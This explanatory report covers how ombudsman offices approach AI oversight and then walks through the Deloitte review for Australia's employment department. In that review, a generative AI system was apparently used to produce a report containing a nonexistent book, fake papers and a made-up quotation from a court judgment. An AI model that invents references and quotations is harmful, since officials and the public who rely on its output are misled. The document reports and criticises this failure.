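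In the record of its chatbot pilot, the European Ombudsman's office predicted that the chatbot would likely help it finish work sooner and with fewer resources. The office's account of its AI use includes no measured savings or error rates, so it is weak evidence that AI has reduced the review burden.

The European Ombudsman proposed that the Commission train the officials who oversee its AI systems to examine the results critically. She also wanted working procedures to encourage these officials to depart from a system's suggestions in some situations. An ombudsman's investigators could benefit from the same training.

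Other offices are working on common rules. In *Letter of Concern* (2026), an ombudsman wrote to colleagues abroad that digital government requires specialist knowledge, time and resources, and that none of them could fully handle it alone. *Ombuds Blog* (2026) reports that the International Ombudsman Institute's board unanimously adopted an ethics guide in May 2026. Under the guide, technology should support human judgment, not replace it.

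A code specifically about technology, the European Ombudsman's *The Code of Good Practice for Ombudsmen Institutions* (2026), followed in October. It is part of a report for the 30th anniversary of the European Network of Ombudsmen, which brings together the EU's ombudsman and national and regional offices. The code covers how these offices should use technology, including AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's ombudsmen mark 30 years with focus on tech, climate, rights* (2026). Common rules could save small offices from writing their own. Members could also share test results, since measuring an AI tool's error rate takes many hours and several offices may use similar tools.

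### The Deloitte review

In December 2024 Australia's employment department, DEWR, hired Deloitte to review the software behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, the penalty system for job seekers. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to the trade news site CFO Dive. This is the price of part of F. It would pay for nearly 5,200 hours of work at the government's rate of A$85.17 an hour, though consultants usually charge more.

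According to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), the contract covered only a review of the IT system against policy and business rules, while a separate legal review examined whether decisions followed the legislation. Deloitte found poor traceability between the system's rules and the law behind them. A lawyer therefore has to work out which section of the law a rule is meant to implement before checking whether it does so correctly.

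DEWR published the 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it credited a law professor at the university with a book Rudge had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Rudge concluded that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*; the headline figure is in US dollars). The book didn't exist. The report also cited nonexistent academic papers and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

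DEWR published a corrected version online in early October that removed the false material and disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI system. Language models are known to invent references, so AI is the most likely cause of the false ones. Deloitte gave up its last instalment and refunded more than A$97,000, about 22 per cent of the original contract. A senator said it should have refunded everything.

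Finding the false references would have been cheap. At ten minutes each, looking up 150 references would take 25 hours and cost about A$2,100 at the government's rate, or 0.5 per cent of this contract. Neither Deloitte nor DEWR caught the errors before publication. An outsider found them for free because the report was public and he knew the field.

Checking the findings would cost far more. Deloitte wrote that the corrections didn't affect the findings, and DEWR agreed that the substance was unchanged. To confirm this, a second reviewer would need access to the software and have to repeat some of the tracing. Redoing a tenth of the work would cost about A$44,000 at the contract price.

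The false references are a good reason to want that second check, but references, whether false or genuine, don't show whether Deloitte read the software correctly. The ombudsman's own investigation found serious faults in the framework, which makes Deloitte's general account more believable but doesn't confirm the details.

One bad report doesn't show how often AI-assisted reviews go wrong, or whether consultants make fewer mistakes without AI. The firms may not know either. Paoli reports that in June 2025 Britain's accounting regulator warned that the four largest firms, including Deloitte, were failing to monitor how AI and other automated tools affected the quality of their audits.
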